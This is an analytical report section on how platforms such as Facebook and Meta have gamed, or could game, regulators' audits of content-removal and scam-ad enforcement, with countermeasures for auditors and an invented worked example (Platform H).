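YouTube and Twitter built the legal complaint into the reporting menu beside each post. Facebook put its form in the Help Center, where users had to supply links, name the sections of the criminal code that the post broke and sign electronically. Most people used the ordinary report button, and Facebook counted none of those reports as complaints under the Act.

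Facebook's removal rate looked normal. It deleted or blocked 21% of the posts that people reported through the form, compared with roughly 27% at YouTube and 11% at Twitter. It was also fairly quick. Of the 114 complaints about insults that led to a removal, Facebook dealt with 86 within 24 hours. Only the number of complaints looked wrong, so a regulator who compared only rates would have missed the problem.

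The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the Act, fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019. The office compared the report with Facebook's separate report on enforcing its own rules and found the two inconsistent (Drabiniok 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). It did not establish how many complaints were missing, but inferred that the number was considerable because people knew the ordinary button far better than the form.

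Facebook replied that its reports followed the law and that the law was unclear. According to the Associated Press (2019), the company said it would appeal "to get the clarity we need" but planned to drop the appeal and make the necessary changes once it resolved the matter with the authorities. In June 2020 the fine was still not final.

By 2021 Facebook had put a link to the form beside each piece of content, and the form filled in the post's address automatically. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) lists 77,671 complaints for the first half of that year, 88 times as many as in 2018. The new link probably caused much of the increase, though not necessarily all of it. Specialist complaints bodies presumably already knew where the form was in 2018, yet their complaints rose even faster than other people's, from 113 to 13,642. The easier form may have encouraged these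 bodies to complain more, or they may have become more active for other reasons.

*Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* (Friehe, 2020) describes how the office Friehe headed investigated reporting routes on several platforms. The screens, steps and wording differed between devices and sometimes between software versions. Platforms changed them often and usually changed them back after days or weeks, so the office had to record every route regularly on every type of device. An auditor who checks a form once, on one phone, may see a temporary version.

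In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was making it unnecessarily hard for EU users to report illegal content. Meta has since promised to let users reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). It will also separate reports of illegal content from reports under its own rules, and drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. The Commission has made these promises binding and given Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026).

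As a result, the number of notices to Facebook and Instagram will probably jump in 2027, even if the amount of illegal content stays the same. Auditors should expect this when they compare Meta's figures from before and after the change.

A regulator can counter steering by requiring platforms to publish the number of reports about intimate images they receive through every channel. The German office has likewise said that a platform with several channels must count the complaints from all of them. Test reports can then show what happens to people who press the most visible button.

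### Averages and denominators

If average removal time counts only removed images, a platform can score better by leaving the hardest cases online. If the platform in the example of ten requests removed its last two images after 400 hours each, its average would rise from 43 hours to about 115, so it would look much slower because it had removed images that victims wanted taken down.

The share of all valid requests met by hour 48 doesn't have this flaw, because late removals don't change it. An auditor who has only the average can compare the number of removals it covers with the number of valid requests. A large gap means the platform has left out many unresolved cases.

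Firms can also choose whether to publish a figure. Pfefferkorn, writing in Techdirt, expects platforms to disclose their average removal time only if it is under 48 hours. If several platforms publish the figure and one doesn't, it makes sense to check that one first.

A firm can also raise its rate by adding easy cases to the denominator. Suppose a platform receives 100 valid requests and meets 50 on time. Its software also finds and deletes 900 copies of the images within minutes. If the platform counts each copy as a met request, its rate rises from 50% to 95% (950 of 1,000), even though the same 50 people still have images online.

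A firm can improve its reported rate by changing a definition while the number of failures stays the same, so platforms should publish counts as well as percentages. A firm that has a good reason to change a definition, such as a new law, can calculate one period's figures under both the old and new definitions.

### Clearing what auditors search for

On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents that describe how Meta handled regulators' searches of its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. The report concerns scam ads, some of which used AI-made celebrity endorsements. Carrier Management (2025) and Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) republished it.

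In 2024, regulators in Japan were searching Meta's ad library as a simple test of how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that Japanese users entered most often, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort.

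Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled lists of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also made searches show only active ads by default, which hid those it had already blocked. Its systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

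Deleting a scam ad protects people, as Stone says, but cleaner search results indicate a cleaner platform only if Meta removes scam ads at the same rate elsewhere. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 scam ads, and an auditor finds 2,000 of them using 50 search terms. If the company deletes 1,900 of those and nothing else, the auditor sees a 95% drop, while the number of scam ads on the platform has fallen by 1.9%.

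The fall in user reports is better evidence because regulators' search terms don't affect it, but it depends on how easy it is to report an ad. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, criticises Meta's tools for reporting scam ads as inadequate. It also describes millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply.

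An auditor can counter this tactic by choosing 100 search terms at random from a longer list, using 50 in the first round and keeping the other 50 secret until the second. If the number of ads falls by 95% for the old terms and 3% for the new ones, the company has probably targeted the old terms in its cleanup. If it falls equally for both, the improvement is probably real. The auditor should also save every result from the first search and include inactive ads, because a system that rechecks ads whenever they appear in a search may remove some before the auditor looks again.

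The counts of nudify ads on Meta's platforms in the previous section have the same weakness. Meta could lower a later count by removing only the ads Indicator was likely to find, so a large drop would be evidence of wider removal only if the later count used new search terms.

### Treating suspected testers better

Platforms may be able to recognise test reports, because testers often use new accounts, write in similar words and report many posts within a few days. A platform could then send these reports to its best moderators while ordinary users wait. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a platform doing this with removal requests, although Meta's keyword lists show that a firm can study how its regulators work.

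Testers can also reveal which accounts they use. When Singapore's media regulator openly flagged the posts that had stayed up after its tests, each company could look up which accounts had reported them. Instagram's results improved sharply the following year. The improvement may well be genuine, but using new accounts for each round would rule out the possibility that Instagram had recognized the test accounts.

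If a platform gave tests special treatment, their results would be better than those of real requests. A regulator can check for this by comparing the tests with a sample from the platform's log. An investigator without access to the log can send reports from two groups of people. Suppose the first group uses accounts from earlier rounds, and the platform removes 57 of the 60 images they report (95%). The second group consists of volunteers with no link to the investigator, and the platform removes 36 of their 60 (60%). A gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

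Both groups need accounts of similar age and activity. If the known testers do better, their results can still serve as an upper limit on the service that ordinary users get.

### Manipulation, ambiguity and mistakes

Auditors have the best evidence of manipulation when its purpose is written in a document. The Meta case comes closest to this. Reuters reviewed documents in which staff described their aim, and Meta disputed the interpretation but did not deny the practice. However, no court or regulator has ruled the practice unlawful, and staff did delete ads that appeared fraudulent.

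In the German case, Friehe wrote that Facebook had decided to count only complaints that came through its relatively hidden form, but its motive for doing so is unproven. The law was six months old, and by the office's account nearly all of the first reports, across all platforms, gave inadequate information on almost every point the law required. Several companies improved their reports after the office opened proceedings. The Act punished negligence as well as intent, so the office did not have to prove that Facebook meant to mislead.

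Some odd figures result from the rules themselves. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to assess the legality of everything they remove, so the low number of illegal posts in the EU database is no sign that anyone is hiding them.

It also helps to ask whether an error makes the firm look better. X's missing records in the EU database make it appear to moderate less than it does, which a firm is unlikely to want. TikTok's posts dated to the year 2000 would add more than two decades to its removal times if the date were accepted. Both errors look more like carelessness or faulty software than manipulation. An error that makes the firm look better, and continues after someone has pointed it out, deserves much more suspicion.

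### Making audits harder to game

The research closest to this problem concerns text watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims that companies and critics make about watermarks by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some claims with public tools. Testing others requires the company's cooperation, and a few can't be verified until independent bodies can audit a company from the inside. The paper also separates evidence about a published method from evidence about the system a company runs, because good results for the method don't show that the company uses it properly.

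The same sorting works for removals:

| Claim by a platform | What it takes to check it |
| --- | --- |
| "People can easily find our removal form" | A phone, a computer and regular visits |
| "We remove images within 48 hours" | Test reports, or real requests followed through a helpline |
| "We reject only invalid requests" | Access to the rejected requests |
| "Our log is complete and nobody has changed it" | An independent auditor with continuing access |

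Auditors can't prevent every kind of manipulation, but they can make cheating riskier, most importantly by choosing cases at random from all requests. If a platform can treat each request differently, its good treatment of predictable test cases is no evidence of how it treats the rest. Random selection keeps the platform from predicting which cases to treat well.

The log also needs checking. A regulator can send test requests, keep the receipts and later demand the whole log, which should show each test request with the right arrival time and outcome. If the platform had dropped or altered 5% of its entries at random, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for clean tests. If it had dropped or altered only 1%, the regulator would need 299 checks. The method fails if the platform recognises the test requests and alters only other entries, so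 some checks should use real requests from a helpline's files.

A regulator could also ask for an exact hash of the log at the end of every day, so that the platform could not secretly change past entries before an inspection. The platform could still record false entries, so the regulator needs the other checks as well. Because the Take It Down Act doesn't require a log, the FTC would probably have to get both the log and the hashes through a settlement or court order.

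### Ranking the measures

The table lists the measures from easiest to hardest to game. The order is a judgement based on the cases and arguments above, since nobody appears to have tested it directly.

| Measure | Ease of gaming | Cost to the auditor | How a firm could improve the figure | What the measure can prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totals and averages in transparency reports | Very easy | Low | Choose what to count | That a firm's own figures conflict |
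| Share of removals reversed on appeal | Very easy | Low | Make appeals difficult | That some removals were mistakes |
| A platform's own prevalence figure | Easy | Low | Loosen the rule | A trend, if the rule and the reviewers stay the same |
| Searches for banned content or ads | Easy | Low | Clean up the likely search terms | A minimum number of violations |
| Marking tests on AI generators | Moderate | Low | Mark files only in the products that auditors test | That a tested product does or doesn't mark its output |
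| Uploads to test AI labels | Moderate | Low | Read only the marks of well-known generators | That a platform labels, or misses, known files |
| Test reports on planted content | Moderate | Medium | Recognise the testers | How a platform treats requests that look valid |
| Re-upload tests | Moderate | Medium | Block all nudity, or the test accounts | Whether copies of removed images get through |
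| Real requests followed through a helpline | Hard | Medium | Give the helpline's clients priority | Individual breaches |
| Random sample of posts, drawn by the auditor | Hard | High | Hide posts from the auditor | How much rule-breaking content is online |
| Random sample of the request log, including rejections | Hard, if the log is complete | High, and needs legal powers | Omit or alter entries | The compliance rate |

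The cheap measures near the top are still worth using because they show where to spend money on the expensive ones. Facebook's complaint total was easy to distort, but comparing it with two competitors and another Facebook report took little effort and led to a fine.

Auditors should combine measures that a firm would have to game in different ways, because two figures from the same transparency report can share an omission. A platform that wanted its report to match both unannounced tests and a random sample of posts would have to distort all three, which is much harder than complying.

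### Four measurements of one platform

The invented Platform H has to follow the 48-hour rule. In six months it received 6,400 removal requests, each about a different image. It rejected 2,400 of them as invalid. Of the other 4,000 images, it removed 3,880 on time. A regulator then compared H's report with three outside measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency report | 97% of valid requests met on time (3,880 of 4,000) |
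| Test reports | 62 of 100 images removed on time, 3 removed late, 35 requests rejected |
| Re-upload test | 96 of 100 identical copies of removed images blocked |
| Prevalence sample | 24 intimate fakes in a random sample of 200,000 of H's 50 million posts |

Each test request had the four parts that the Act requires and came from a different account. The regulator also asked H whether anyone had requested the removal of any of the 24 fakes. Nobody had reported 15 of them, and H had rejected the requests about the other nine.

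The gap between the 97% in H's report and the 62% in the tests comes from which requests H accepts. H accepted 65 of the test requests, and removed 62 of those images on time and three late. That on-time rate of 95% is close to the reported 97%, so slow moderators don't explain the gap. The gap is also too large for chance to explain. If H had treated testers better than other users, the tests would have scored higher than the report.

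Suppose H wrongly rejects 35% of valid requests. The 4,000 it accepted would then be 65% of about 6,150 valid requests, so about 2,150 of its 2,400 rejections would be wrong. H's compliance rate would be 63% (3,880 of 6,150), almost the same as in the tests.

The prevalence sample provides a separate check. If those 2,150 images were still online, a sample of 200,000 posts out of 50 million should contain about nine of them, and the regulator found nine. The 120 accepted requests that H met late or not at all would add less than one.

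The re-upload result is consistent with this too. H blocks copies of images it has removed, so its hash matching works. But images H refused to remove never get onto the hash list, and a test that starts with removed images can't detect that gap.

The test may overstate how often H rejects real victims. In 33 of the 35 rejections, H asked for an identity document, which real victims can send but invented people don't have. The nine rejected requests in the prevalence sample suggest that real victims have trouble too, but that is a small number, and some of those requests may have been incomplete.

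By H's own figures, it met 3,880 of 6,400 requests, so its compliance rate would be 61% even if every rejection was wrong. If the log is complete, the true rate is therefore between 61% and 97%.

To narrow that range, the regulator should next request a random sample of 300 of the 2,400 rejected requests, with the reason for each, and judge them against the Act:

| Valid requests among the 300 | Estimated wrongful rejections | H's compliance rate |
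| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 (10%) | 240 | 92% |
| 150 (50%) | 1,200 | 75% |
| 270 (90%) | 2,160 | 63% |

If only 30 were valid, H was mostly right to reject real requests, and the main problem is how it treats testers. If 270 were valid, H has been enforcing a condition that isn't in the Act. The regulator should then ask for the instructions to moderators, the date H introduced the identity check, and any internal messages about the check's effect on the published rate. Those messages could show whether H misread the law or wanted a better figure. H should reconsider the rejected requests in the meantime, because many of the images are probably still online.
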